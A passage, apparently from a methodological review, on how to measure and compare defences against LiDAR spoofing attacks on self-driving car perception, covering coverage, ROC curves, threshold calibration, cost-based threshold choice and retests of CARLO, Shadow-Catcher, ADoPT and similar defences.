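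The test of 3D-TC2 has a similar gap. The recordings contain 404 key frames, and *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* gives no reason for attacking only 362 of them. The defence needs 20 earlier frames, and these recordings have a key frame about every ten frames. The first two key frames of each scene therefore come too early, which would account for about 20 of the 42 missing key frames. If this is the explanation, their omission does not matter for a car that has already recorded 20 frames. The cause of the remaining 22 or so is unknown.

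A benchmark can also fall entirely outside a defence's region of interest. In ATLAS, Zhang and colleagues placed ghosts no closer than 15 metres, so Shadow-Catcher's attack coverage on the benchmark would be zero. A report that it detected none of the ATLAS ghosts would be correct for the car but would not measure how well the shadow check works. Similarly, Capraru and colleagues found that Shadow-Catcher fails beyond 10 metres on wet roads, but its developers had not recommended it for that distance even on dry roads.

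### Reject options and inconclusive medical tests

Machine learning models that can decline to answer are said to have a reject option. The standard way to evaluate them is to report the error rate on the answered cases together with the coverage, which is the share of cases answered. In 1970, C. K. Chow published the basic rule for when to decline. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and d for declining, the model should decline whenever its most probable answer has a probability below 1 − d. With d = 0.2, it answers only when that probability is at least 80%. Raising this threshold usually lowers the error rate and never raises coverage, so researchers plot one against the other instead of choosing a single point.

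Testers of sensor defences could plot the same kind of curve for distance, with regions that end at 10, 15, 20 and 30 metres. Hallyburton and colleagues did something similar when they tested CARLO at several distances. A curve would make it harder to present a defence that works only at short range as highly accurate.

A bank's model might pass an unclear cheque to a clerk, which adds a few minutes of work, but a self-driving car has no one to review the cases its defence declines to judge. If the defence gives no verdict, the planner normally treats the object as real, so declining to judge a ghost object has the same effect as accepting it. If a defence that searches for hidden objects gives no verdict, the car carries on as if the road were clear.

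Medical researchers have a similar problem with blurred scans and samples too small to analyse. Under STARD, a guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, they should explain how they handled inconclusive results. They can keep these patients in the count by adding a row to the usual table of four outcomes. The row shows how many people with and without the disease had no clear result.

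Whether dropping samples biases the result depends on why they are dropped. Corrupted files in a driving dataset are lost at random, so the remaining samples still represent the whole dataset. Dropping ghosts that are too far away to check leaves the easier cases, and the attacker may have chosen the distance to make the ghost uncheckable.

The most cautious medical approach, intention to diagnose, counts every inconclusive result as an error. Sick patients without a clear result count as misses, and healthy ones count as false alarms. In the worked example, this gives a TPR of 38% and an FPR of (100 + 8,000) / 10,000 = 81%. This FPR would be unfairly high for a defence that raises no alarm outside its region, because not raising an alarm about a real car isn't a false alarm.

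The calculation can still show how a different policy would perform. If the car treated every object that the defence couldn't check as suspicious, it would flag 980 of the 1,000 attacks, a TPR of 98%, but also 81% of the benign samples, which is too many false alarms for any car to drive with. The developers have to specify what the car does with unchecked objects before anyone can turn coverage into a rate for the whole system.

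### Reporting coverage and comparing defences

Testers should report coverage, and the counts behind it, separately for attack and benign data. They should also give the rates both inside the region and over all samples. In the worked example, readers would need only six numbers: 1,000, 400 and 380 for the attacks, and 10,000, 2,000 and 100 for the benign samples. Bouferroum and colleagues do part of this for MirrorGuard by listing the drives, scans and scored scans in each dataset.

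Breaking down attack coverage by distance and object class would help even more, because readers could then weight the results by the mix of attacks they expect. A reader who expects every ghost to appear at 15 metres, for example, could use the TPR for that distance instead of the overall rate. Sample size limits this approach, since dividing 600 ghosts into ten distances and three classes leaves only 20 in each group.

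Comparing two defences requires a further step, because each may have its own region of interest. The table labels the defence from the earlier example A and adds an invented defence B, which covers everything A covers and more.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks inside own region, of 1,000 | 400 | 800 |
| Attacks flagged | 380 | 640 |
| TPR in own region | 95% | 80% |
| TPR on the 400 shared attacks | 95% | 93% |
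| TPR on all attacks | 38% | 64% |
| Benign samples inside own region, of 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Benign samples flagged | 100 | 320 |
| FPR in own region | 5% | 4% |
| FPR on the 2,000 shared benign samples | 5% | 4% |
| FPR on all benign samples | 1% | 3.2% |

A and B perform almost equally well on the samples they share. If each team publishes only the TPR for its own region, A seems far better, at 95% against 80%, mostly because B's region also includes harder cases. Over all samples, B catches many more attacks but raises more than three times as many false alarms, so the choice depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

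Samples in both defences' regions of interest give the fairest comparison, but they may be few or unusually easy. With LiDAR defences, they will often be nearby ghosts, which are the easiest to recognise as too sparse. Two defences with separate regions, such as one for cars and one for pedestrians, share no samples. A tester can always calculate rates over all samples, but can also favour either defence by adding more attacks of the kind it covers.

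Developers should also fix the region before they see the test results, and define it by properties the defence can measure on the road. Distance and object class qualify, because the object detector reports both. "Ghosts with at most 200 returns" can't be used, because the car can't know which objects are ghosts. Limits of this kind describe the attacker and have no counterpart in the benign data. The set of mirror attacks that Bouferroum and colleagues declare for MirrorGuard is another example. Testers should state such limits as assumptions about the attack, not use them to calculate coverage.

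Shadow-Catcher's 10-metre limit is a fairly good example to follow, because Hau and colleagues derived it from the density of returns instead of from the distance at which detection began to fail. However, they used KITTI both to set the limit and to test the defence. Fixing a region in advance offers less protection against a favourable choice when researchers have worked with the same public recordings for years and already know which scenes cause trouble. New recordings, or a test set held by someone other than the developers, would make it easier to check that the region was chosen independently of the results.

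## Setting the alarm threshold

Lowering the threshold makes a defence catch more attacks but also flag more benign samples. Every published pair of TPR and FPR therefore applies to only one threshold, and developers can reach almost any TPR if they accept the resulting FPR.

### ROC curves and the area under them

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. As the threshold falls, the curve goes from 0% for both rates, where the defence flags nothing, to 100% for both, where it flags everything. Random scores give a straight diagonal line.

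The area under the curve summarises this in one number, which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. It equals the probability that a random attack sample scores higher than a random benign one. De Paula, Mouriño and Domingues (2026) explain this for medical tests in *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection*.

The area under the ROC curve gives all false positive rates equal weight, although only the lowest are acceptable in a car. For example, with an invented defence C, 90% of ghosts score higher than every real object, and the other 10% score just like real objects. With a second invented defence, D, 90% of real objects score lower than every ghost, and the other 10% score just like ghosts. Both have an area of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

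| FPR | TPR of C | TPR of D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 90.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 90.0% | 1% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 10% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 91.0% | 100% |

Defence D is better than defence C at false positive rates above about 9%, but no car could drive with that many false alarms. At a rate of 0.1%, C catches 90 times as many ghosts as D.

On a chart with linear axes 10 cm wide, false positive rates (FPRs) up to 0.1% take up a tenth of a millimetre. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), a paper on attacks that reveal whether a record was in a model's training data, therefore recommends using logarithmic axes and reporting the true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. One attack it examines has a TPR of 0% at an FPR of 0.1%.

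Testers can also calculate the area under only part of the curve. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, recommend stopping at the highest FPR that the application can tolerate. Between FPRs of 0% and 1%, C has an average TPR of 90% and D only 5%. The full and partial areas can rank models in opposite orders. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) gives an example in which the model with the larger full area has the smaller area between FPRs of 10% and 20%.

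Measuring the low end of the curve also requires many benign samples. A later step of the Shadow-Catcher study had 2,202 real shadows. In a test with that many benign samples, a single false alarm gives an FPR of 0.045%, so the test can't measure a rate of 0.001%.

### How Shadow-Catcher scores a shadow

To score the returns behind a box, Shadow-Catcher

1. draws lines from the LiDAR through the corners of the box and keeps the two outermost as the sides of the expected shadow,
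2. calculates the length of the shadow,
3. collects the returns inside this area, up to a set height above the ground, and
4. weights the returns by position and combines them into a score between 0 and 1.

The length follows from similar triangles:

l = d × h / (H − h)

where d is the distance to the far side of the object, h is the object's height and H is the height of the LiDAR. If the LiDAR is 1.8 metres above the ground, a car 1.5 metres tall whose far side is 8 metres away casts a shadow 40 metres long. For an object as tall as the LiDAR, the formula gives no finite length, so the sensor's range has to set the limit.

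Returns close behind the object and near the centre line of the shadow count most. Let a be a return's position along the shadow, from 0 at the object to 1 at the far end, and b its position across the shadow, from 0 on the centre line to 1 at the edge. Hau and colleagues use weights that are equivalent to

w_start = 0.5^(a/α)
w_mid = 0.5^(b/α)

The parameter α sets how quickly the weights fall. With w_min = 0.5^(1/α) as the lowest possible weight and T as the number of returns in the shadow,

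score = (Σ (w_start × w_mid) − T × w_min²) / (T × (1 − w_min²)).

If α is 0.5, for example, a single return 10% of the way along the shadow and 10% of the way out from the centre line gives a score of 0.74. A single return 80% of the way along and 70% of the way out gives 0.07. At the published threshold of 0.2, Shadow-Catcher would flag the first object and accept the second.

The weighting makes the defence less sensitive to errors in the calculated shadows. Boxes are usually larger than the objects inside them, so the calculated shadow tends to include some ordinary ground at its edges. When Hau and colleagues compared calculated shadows with 597 they had drawn by hand, the median overlap was 76%.

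The formula divides by T, so the score is an average and extra returns can lower it. In the example above, adding ten returns at the distant position to the one at the near position reduces the score from 0.74 to 0.13, below the threshold, so a shadow that failed with one return would pass with eleven.

Objects with a high score go to a follow-up model, which clusters the returns in the shadow and estimates whether each object is a ghost or a real object whose shadow an attacker has disturbed. Hau and colleagues suggest that this model could also correct some false alarms. The published TPR and FPR are for the shadow score alone, so the share of real objects that the complete system rejects could be lower than 6.9%.

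### The threshold of 0.2

Hau and colleagues used 200 KITTI scenes for each of the three types of ghost to compare several ways of defining the shadow: a flat area seen from above, a volume that follows the beams, and volumes with a uniform height between 0.1 and 0.6 metres. A uniform height of 0.2 metres worked best, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.94 for cars, 0.95 for pedestrians and 0.96 for cyclists. A volume this low excludes overhanging branches and signs, which can produce returns above a real shadow.

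They then chose a score of 0.2 as the threshold with the best trade-off, without defining "best". This threshold gave a TPR of 94% and an FPR of 6.9% across all three types. The paper reports an accuracy of 94%, but the project page by Hau and colleagues gives 93%. If the test contained 600 ghosts and about 2,200 real objects, the two rates give an accuracy of 93%.

Changing the threshold would do little to reduce either of the main errors that Hau and colleagues found. Most of the missed ghosts stood above patches without ground returns. Such a ghost has an empty shadow, like an ideal real object, so no useful threshold separates the two, though they expect better sensors to reduce these misses. The false alarms came from real objects with a larger object behind them. A pedestrian standing just in front of a lorry, for example, can have returns in the most heavily weighted part of the shadow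 and score as high as a ghost. If most of the 6.9% are cases like this, Shadow-Catcher resembles defence D, and a higher threshold would miss many ghosts before it removed many false alarms.

### Choosing the threshold on separate data

Hau and colleagues chose the shadow's shape, its height and the threshold on the same 600 scenes that gave the published rates. They describe a split into 80% training data and 20% test data only for the follow-up model, and even there they used the test data to pick the classifier with the largest area under the curve from the six they had trained. The 94% and 6.9% therefore measure how well the chosen settings fit these scenes, and new scenes would probably give somewhat worse rates. Hallyburton and colleagues made the same criticism.

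Choosing the best setting on the test data also favours settings that scored well by chance. With 600 ghosts, chance shifts a measured TPR of 94% by about one percentage point. If six heights were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest of the six measured TPRs would be 1.3 points too high on average. All the heights were tested on the same ghosts, so their errors are correlated and the bias should be smaller. Tuning on the test data probably changed Shadow-Catcher's rates by about a point, which matters less than whether the threshold works in other cities and with other sensors.

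The bias can be far larger when developers have more to choose from. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, audited nine systems that detect intruders on computers and found that four used the test labels to choose a model or threshold. They also retrained 160 models, saved seven versions of each during training, and compared the version that did best on the test data with the final one. The average detection score was 0.16 to 0.33 lower with the final version, on a scale from 0 to 1, though the ranking of the systems stayed the same.

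Arp and colleagues include this practice among ten common pitfalls in security research, and each of the 30 papers they reviewed had at least three. They point out that it's easy to avoid. Developers need one set of data to build the score, another to choose the threshold and a third, left untouched until the end, to measure the rates. All frames from one drive should go into the same set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. All attacked and clean versions of the same scene should also go into the same set.

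Setting the threshold on separate data doesn't guarantee that the defence will stay within a chosen FPR. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) reports a simulation in which 1,000 researchers each set the lowest threshold that kept their measured FPR at or below 5%. The true FPR was above 5% for about half of them. Averaging over five parts of the data didn't help.

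Tong and colleagues instead leave a safety margin. They sort the scores of n benign samples that played no part in building the score and use the k-th lowest as the threshold. The probability that the true FPR exceeds a limit f is then at most

Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × (1 − f)^j × f^(n − j)

and they choose the smallest k for which this is no more than, say, 5%. With 1,000 real objects and a limit of 5%, the threshold has to be high enough that only 38 of the objects exceed it, not 50.

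To limit the false alarm rate to f with 95% confidence, the method needs at least log(0.05) / log(1 − f) independent benign samples. That is 59 samples for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. To limit Shadow-Catcher to one false alarm an hour at 100 objects a second, developers would need about a million independent real objects. This step needs no attack samples, so developers can collect the data on ordinary drives.

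Some developers set the threshold at the highest score in their benign data, so the FPR depends on how much data they collected. Moon and colleagues show that if calibration and test samples come from the same distribution, a new benign sample exceeds the highest of N scores with probability 1 / (N + 1). When they reduced the calibration data for one intrusion detector, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, although the detector and the test data were unchanged. MirrorGuard's brightness threshold has a similar weakness if the simulated drive used to set it contained too few kinds of surface.

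### Weighing misses against false alarms

Calibration can keep a defence below a chosen FPR, but developers still have to decide which FPR is acceptable. The usual rule is to minimise the expected cost. Let p be the share of samples that contain an attack, M the cost of missing one and A the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per sample is

p × M × (1 − TPR) + (1 − p) × A × FPR.

Lowering the threshold adds some TPR and some FPR. It pays as long as the ROC curve's slope, which is the extra TPR divided by the extra FPR, is greater than

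(1 − p) × A / (p × M).

The value of p must be estimated from real driving. De Paula and colleagues warn against taking it from the test data, where the researchers decide how many positive cases to include. A common shortcut is to use the Youden index, which means choosing the threshold with the largest difference between TPR and FPR. This is right only if the slope above equals 1, for example when half of the samples are attacks and both errors cost the same. In De Paula and colleagues' analysis of coronavirus antibody tests, the expected-cost rule reduced the estimated cost by up to 63% compared with the Youden index.

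Maximising accuracy also treats missed attacks and false alarms as equally harmful. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. They argue that the area under the ROC curve doesn't solve the problem, because it averages over thresholds that depend on the model's scores instead of on the harm each error does.

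The rule gives opposite answers for C and D. D's curve never has a slope above 10, so if attacks are rare, it is best to switch D off unless a false alarm does almost no harm. C catches 90% of ghosts without any false alarms, so it is worth using almost regardless of how much harm a false alarm would do.

For Shadow-Catcher, the published rates are enough to calculate when the threshold of 0.2 is better than no defence. With 1 ghost in 100,000 objects, the invented base rate used earlier, a missed ghost must cost at least

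99,999 × 0.069 / 0.94 ≈ 7,300

times as much as a false alarm. That is conceivable if an alarm only adds a line to a log. It isn't if an alarm removes a real pedestrian from the planner's list, because hitting a pedestrian is usually worse than braking for nothing.

The best threshold can be calculated for an invented defence whose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for real objects and 3 for ghosts. At a threshold of 1.5, it has a TPR of 93.3% and an FPR of 6.7%, close to Shadow-Catcher's. Its area of 0.98 is larger, so the example is somewhat generous. For these curves, the best threshold is

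1.5 + ln((1 − p) × A / (p × M)) / 3.

The table is again based on 1 ghost in 100,000 objects. A needless warning counts as a loss of 1 unit, needless hard braking as 1,000 and deleting a real pedestrian as 10,000. The last two columns give the expected loss per 100,000 objects.

| Response to an alarm | A | M | Best threshold | TPR | FPR | Cost with defence | Cost without defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
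| Warning that prevents the braking | 1 | 1,000 | 3.04 | 48.6% | 0.12% | 634 | 1,000 |
| Warning that prevents it one time in ten | 1 | 100 | 3.80 | 21.1% | 0.007% | 86 | 100 |
| Deletion of the pedestrian | 10,000 | 1,000 | 6.11 | 0.1% | 1 in 2 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 |

M is the harm that catching the ghost would avoid, so it is smaller in the second row, where the car usually brakes despite the warning. All these harm values are guesses, but the threshold isn't very sensitive to them. If attacks are ten times rarer or a false alarm does ten times as much harm, the threshold rises by only 0.77.

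If the defence deletes pedestrians, the best threshold is so high that the defence almost never acts. At a threshold of 1.5, the expected loss would be about 67 million instead of 1,000. Developers also couldn't check an FPR of 1 in 2 billion, since they would need to test about 6 billion independent pedestrians. A score of this quality shouldn't be the only basis for deleting pedestrians, but it could still be useful for warnings. Hau and colleagues suggest using Shadow-Catcher to give hints to passengers, operators or other software, and to analyse incidents afterwards.

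Developers could also set separate thresholds for different objects. Deleting a real car far off to the side does little harm, so a lower threshold may be acceptable for that car than for a pedestrian straight ahead. Each threshold needs its own calibration data and published rates.

The least certain quantity in the rule is p, because attackers decide how often to attack. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, avoid estimating it by assuming that one attack occurs within a fixed period and starts at the worst possible moment. They then minimise the combined losses from false alarms over the period and damage done before detection. The length of the period replaces p, since a longer period means more false alarms for each attack.

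They also let the threshold change over time, so that the defence is more sensitive when an attack would do more damage. In their simulated water network, this led to lower losses than a fixed threshold. It may help less in a car that deletes flagged objects. The best threshold there depends on how harmful braking for a ghost is relative to deleting a real pedestrian, and both are more dangerous at higher speeds.

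## Comparing defences on the same data

Anyone choosing between defences has to compare rates that different teams measured in different ways. The table lists the main published results for five defences against ghost objects.

| Defence | Data | Attack | What is counted | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | KITTI | Ghost cars of up to 200 returns | Attempts | 5.5% still succeed |
| Shadow-Catcher | KITTI | Ghost cars, pedestrians and cyclists | Objects | TPR 94%, FPR 6.9% |
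| 3D-TC2 | nuScenes | Ghost cars in a single frame | Ghosts that fooled the object detector | 98% flagged |
| ADoPT | nuScenes | Ghost cars of up to 64 returns | Frames | TPR 85.4%, FPR 9.3% |
| MirrorGuard | Own recordings | Mirror reflections | Returns | 96.3% removed |

When Cho and colleagues ran ADoPT and 3D-TC2 on the same sparse ghosts, ADoPT had the higher TPR and the lower FPR, even though 3D-TC2 is the best and ADoPT the worst by the figures above. MirrorGuard can't be ranked, because Bouferroum and colleagues know of no earlier software that removes individual returns produced by a physical mirror.

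Even within one paper, defences may be evaluated with different measures. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) presents one defence that cuts the success rate of false-object attacks to under 20%, and another that cuts safety-critical incidents to under 5%. The second isn't necessarily four times better, because a successful attack doesn't always cause an incident.

Using the same dataset and the same kind of attack is not enough either. When Sun and colleagues added ghost cars to KITTI scenes, the average precision of the PointPillars object detector fell from 76.9% to 56.7% on cars of moderate difficulty. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Exorcising “Wraith”*, used the same detector, dataset and kind of ghost, but average precision fell only from 72.3% to 70.1%. The two teams score boxes differently, and their ghosts may also have differed in strength. To restore the original precision, a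 defence would have to recover 20.2 percentage points in the first test but only 2.2 in the second.

### CARLO's two checks

CARLO examines each box that the object detector draws. Its free space check divides the box into cubes with 25 cm sides and calculates

f = cubes that laser beams crossed unhindered / all cubes in the box.

Its laser penetration check looks at the wedge of space that the sensor sees through the box, and calculates

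g = returns behind the box / returns in front of, inside and behind the box.

About nine in ten beams pass through a nearby ghost of 200 returns and hit the road or wall behind it, so its g is about 90%, whereas a real car has a low g because it stops most of the beams.

Sun and colleagues measured both ratios on real cars from KITTI's training data and on 600 ghosts they generated. The free space ratios of the two groups didn't overlap, even when the boxes fitted imprecisely. The penetration ratios did overlap when the boxes were imprecise, because returns from the ground interfered. But the free space check takes about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, while the penetration check takes only 5.

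CARLO therefore runs the penetration check first, with two thresholds. It accepts boxes with a clearly low ratio, rejects those with a clearly high one and sends the rest to the slower free space check. It takes an average of 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle, which suggests that only 3 or 4 boxes in 100 need the slower check.

CARLO cut the mean ASR from about 80% to 5.5%. For the strongest attacks, with close to 200 returns, the ASR fell from more than 95% to below 9.5%. The test used about 11,300 KITTI frames but only 200 different ghost shapes. Half of these came from the same simulation software as the 600 ghosts used to set the thresholds, so the test is weak evidence of how well CARLO detects ghosts made in other ways.

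### The retest in *Exorcising “Wraith”*

Xiao and colleagues compared CARLO and Shadow-Catcher with their own defence, the local objectness predictor (LOP). They had noticed that a ghost can look like a car overall while its parts do not, and that ghosts are too sparse for their distance. A fixed rule about density would also reject half-hidden cars, so they trained a neural network to learn the relationship. LOP

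1. divides the scene into columns measuring 1 by 1 metre,
2. uses the network to judge whether the returns in each column, given their distance from the sensor, belong to a real object,
3. counts these verdicts for all the columns that a box touches, and
4. deletes the box if the share judged real is no higher than a limit, usually 50% or 60%.

The network learns from ordinary labelled scenes and needs no attack samples. However, the researchers developed the idea by studying 1,000 ghosts from the same three attacks they later used in the test.

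One of these attacks copies sparse returns from real cars to a position near the victim, as Sun and colleagues did. Another adds returns at random and adjusts them to raise the object detector's confidence. The third imitates a specially shaped object at the roadside. Xiao and colleagues used three object detectors, PointPillars, PointRCNN and PV-RCNN, but ran the roadside attack only on PointRCNN. They also tested two general methods of cleaning point clouds, random sampling and statistical outlier removal.

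The main charts plot 1 − ASR against the object detector's precision on cars, the share of its boxes that match real cars. LOP removed at least 70% of ghost cars in most cases, while the best earlier defence removed less than 30% for a similar loss in the object detector's performance.

That condition matters because outlier removal sometimes stopped more ghosts than LOP, though by less than five percentage points. Xiao and colleagues still prefer LOP because the object detector had higher precision and average precision under attack with it. On clean data, outlier removal lowered PointPillars' precision by only about 0.1 points, so someone who weighed the trade-offs differently might prefer outlier removal.

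Both axes of these charts have weaknesses. The measure 1 − ASR counts attacks that would have failed anyway as successes for the defence. In another of the paper's tests, 91% of attempts against PointRCNN failed without any defence.

Precision can rise even when a defence deletes real cars. Suppose an object detector draws 100 boxes, 80 of them around real cars, and the defence deletes 10 real boxes and 10 false ones. Precision rises from 80% to 70 / 80 = 87.5%, but the planner no longer receives one in eight of the real cars the detector found. LOP raised precision on clean data for all three detectors, so part of its advantage comes from correcting ordinary mistakes.

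Xiao and colleagues give no false positive rate for LOP, but they report in their conference slides that about 13% of its false positives were within 10 metres, close enough to affect driving almost immediately, and 17% were within 20 metres. Most were more than 20 metres away.

### Shadow-Catcher at three thresholds

The retest also shows how poorly a threshold can work on boxes from a different source. Hau and colleagues chose Shadow-Catcher's threshold of 0.2 using boxes from human labels, whereas Xiao and colleagues applied it to boxes produced by PointPillars. The table gives the results for cars, with one LOP setting for comparison.

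| Defence | Average precision, no attack | Precision, no attack | Average precision, copied cars | Average precision, adjusted random returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.34% | 78.99% | 70.06% | 68.57% |
| Shadow-Catcher, 0.2 | 50.58% | 70.25% | 47.72% | 57.81% |
| Shadow-Catcher, 0.4 | 77.41% | 77.31% | 75.46% | 75.03% |
| Shadow-Catcher, 0.6 | 79.47% | 76.91% | 77.05% | 75.95% |
| LOP (PointNet, limit 50%) | 72.86% | 81.77% | 70.92% | 69.50% |

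At its published threshold of 0.2, Shadow-Catcher cut average precision under the copied-car attack from 70.06% to 47.72%. At a threshold of 0.4, it raised average precision to 75.46%. The loss at 0.2 was almost as large without an attack, so the defence must have been deleting many real cars. Shadow-Catcher would have looked useless in a comparison that used only the published threshold, but it would have ranked ahead of LOP in one that used only average precision at 0.4.

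These figures don't show how many ghosts got past the defences. Xiao and colleagues report that LOP stopped more of them, but Shadow-Catcher deletes fewer boxes at a higher threshold, so although its average precision is better, it may detect fewer ghosts.

Average precision rises at 0.4 while precision falls, which seems odd. One possible explanation is that Shadow-Catcher removed many false boxes in which PointPillars had little confidence. Such boxes lower average precision but don't affect the precision column, which includes only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. The rebuilt defence may also differ from the original. Xiao and colleagues describe its score as using the returns inside an object's box, whereas the original scores the returns in the shadow behind the object. This may just be loose wording.

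### Average precision and false alarms

Average precision combines the object detector's precision and its recall, the share of real cars that it finds. Xiao and colleagues calculate it as

AP = (1/11) × Σ (from i = 0 to 10) P(i/10),

where P(r) is the highest precision that the object detector reaches at a recall of at least r. If it never reaches that recall, P(r) is zero.

Unlike a defence's FPR, average precision measures the quality of the list of objects that reaches the planner. It accounts for the real cars that the object detector missed and the false boxes it produced, so a defence gets credit for deleting those boxes.

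Average precision can hide a defence's false alarms. Suppose an object detector finds 85% of cars and draws no false boxes. Its average precision, measured at 11 recall levels, is 9/11, or 81.8%, because the detector reaches the nine levels from 0% to 80%. If a defence wrongly deletes 5% of the cars found, recall drops to 80.75% and average precision doesn't change. If it deletes 6%, recall drops just below 80% and average precision falls to 8/11, or 72.7%. Real detectors draw some false boxes, which usually smooths out these jumps. Versions of the measure with more recall levels also have smaller jumps.

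Average precision can also fail to reveal ghost objects, as in the ATLAS tests by Zhang and colleagues. A comparison therefore needs the TPR, the FPR and average precision, preferably with the FPR broken down by distance.

### Developers who test their own defence

Xiao and colleagues had an interest in LOP doing well, as most researchers do when they compare their own method with earlier ones. Even honest researchers can favour their own method, because they know which settings suit it and will usually notice if it performs suspiciously badly, but may accept a poor result from a rival method as normal.

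Xiao and colleagues, for example, ran CARLO's two checks as separate defences, each with thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so they never tested the two-stage version that Sun and colleagues designed. In their tests, the penetration check took about 0.5 seconds per frame, including the object detector, and the free space check took 2.5 seconds. Sun and colleagues' original version took 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle for both checks combined. LOP took at least 1.3 seconds in the same comparison, but its developers then optimised it for the Apollo driving system and reduced the extra time to 9 milliseconds. They report no similar optimisation for the other defences.

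Xiao and colleagues tried three thresholds for Shadow-Catcher and published the ones at which it scored higher than LOP on average precision. Many comparisons test a rival defence only at its default setting, which would have hidden these results.

### ADoPT against CARLO and 3D-TC2

Cho and colleagues designed ADoPT to work without the object detector's boxes, which often fit small objects badly. It

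1. estimates how each return moved between successive frames, with a penalty if neighbouring returns drift apart,
2. uses these movements to shift ten past frames forward to the present,
3. merges them with the newest frame and groups nearby returns into clusters, and
4. discards every cluster that contains a past return, then raises an alarm if enough new returns remain.

The comparison used the nuScenes dataset. Among the dense-ghost frames from 3D-TC2's developers, ADoPT flagged 97.2% of those with ghost cars, 98.3% of those with ghost cyclists and 95.2% of those with ghost pedestrians, at a false positive rate of 4.5%. CARLO flagged 48% to 49% of attacked frames and 47.2% of benign ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

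For sparse ghosts, they followed Sun and colleagues' method to create 355 attacked frames. The last column of the table estimates how often each defence detected the attack itself, rather than raising a false alarm elsewhere in the frame. If false alarms are independent of the attack and as common in attacked frames as in benign ones, the share of attacks that a defence detects is (TPR − FPR) / (1 − FPR).

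| Defence | Object detector | FPR | TPR | Attacks spotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | PointPillars | 47.9% | 54.4% | 12% |
| 3D-TC2 | PointPillars | 16.6% | 53.5% | 44% |
| 3D-TC2 | SECOND | 16.3% | 84.2% | 81% |
| ADoPT | None | 9.3% | 85.4% | 84% |

CARLO's results are much worse here than on KITTI, partly because they are counted per frame. If a frame contains 25 boxes, an independent 2.5% chance of wrongly flagging each one would produce a false alarm in 47% of frames. Counting per frame doesn't explain why CARLO missed most of the ghosts. Ratios measured on KITTI may not carry over to nuScenes, because the nuScenes LiDAR has 32 lasers and KITTI's has 64. Cho and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted CARLO's thresholds. Two of them helped develop CARLO, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

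The denominator of the TPR is also unclear. Cho and colleagues give an ASR below 21% for sparse attacks. If 3D-TC2 flagged every ghost that the object detector reported, plus its usual 16.3% of the other frames, it would flag at most 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.163 = 34% of attacked frames, far below the 84.2% in the table. Perhaps the 355 frames include only successful attacks, or the TPR for 3D-TC2 leaves out failed attacks. The 21% may also refer to a different object detector.

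ADoPT has two main settings, the minimum number of returns in a cluster and the maximum distance between neighbouring returns. Cho and colleagues chose the pair that minimised

√(FPR² + (1 − TPR)²),

the distance on the ROC chart from a perfect defence. This gave 17 returns and a distance of 0.25 for dense ghosts, and 9 returns and 0.75 for sparse ones. The rates at these settings are the published results, so the thresholds suit the test data.

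A car's designers can't know in advance which kind of ghost an attacker will use. If the car ran ADoPT with both settings at once, and the published false positive rates held, it would raise an alarm in 9.3% to 13.8% of benign frames. At ten frames a second, even 9.3% is almost one false alarm a second.

The selection rule also treats a percentage point of FPR as no worse than a percentage point of missed attacks. The chosen sparse setting has a distance of 0.173. A setting with a TPR of 82% and an FPR of 0.1% would raise 93 times fewer false alarms, but the rule would reject it because its distance would be 0.180.

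Defences also differ in speed, which the rates don't measure. ADoPT takes 2.1 seconds to process a frame, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 29 metres. Cho and colleagues could reduce this to 0.7 seconds while keeping about 87% of the original accuracy.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

*Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer between datasets more systematically. Its model predicts which parts of the surroundings a LiDAR can see, so that defences comparing sensors or vehicles don't treat an object as suspicious merely because something blocked one sensor's view. The paper also proposes flagging a possible attack where the model is unusually uncertain, but its tests across datasets measured only the visibility predictions.

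They trained versions of the model on simulated driving from CARLA, on nuScenes and on recordings from a small indoor robot, then tested each version on all three. In the attacked data, they added as many as 150 false returns to each point cloud. The table gives the recall on attacked data for models that were also trained on attacks. Recall here is the share of visible map cells that the model marks as visible.

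| Test data | Trained on CARLA | Trained on nuScenes | Trained on robot data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| nuScenes | 76% | 77% | 55% |
| Robot data | 81% | 83% | 72% |

The model trained on nuScenes transferred well, with higher recall on the robot data than the model trained on that data. The model trained on robot data transferred badly, perhaps because its training data came from only two indoor scenes, compared with 700 driving scenes in nuScenes. Its recall on attacked nuScenes data was low, but reporting only its precision (97%) or its accuracy (89%) would have hidden this. Lowering the threshold for marking a cell as visible might recover some of the lost recall.

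These are rates per map cell, not detection rates for attacks. But a defence that checks only the areas marked as visible would cover less if it used the robot's model. Developers of attack detectors could run tests in the same kind of grid, fixing the threshold on the training dataset, to find out how much a published rate depends on one city and one sensor.

### Making a fair comparison

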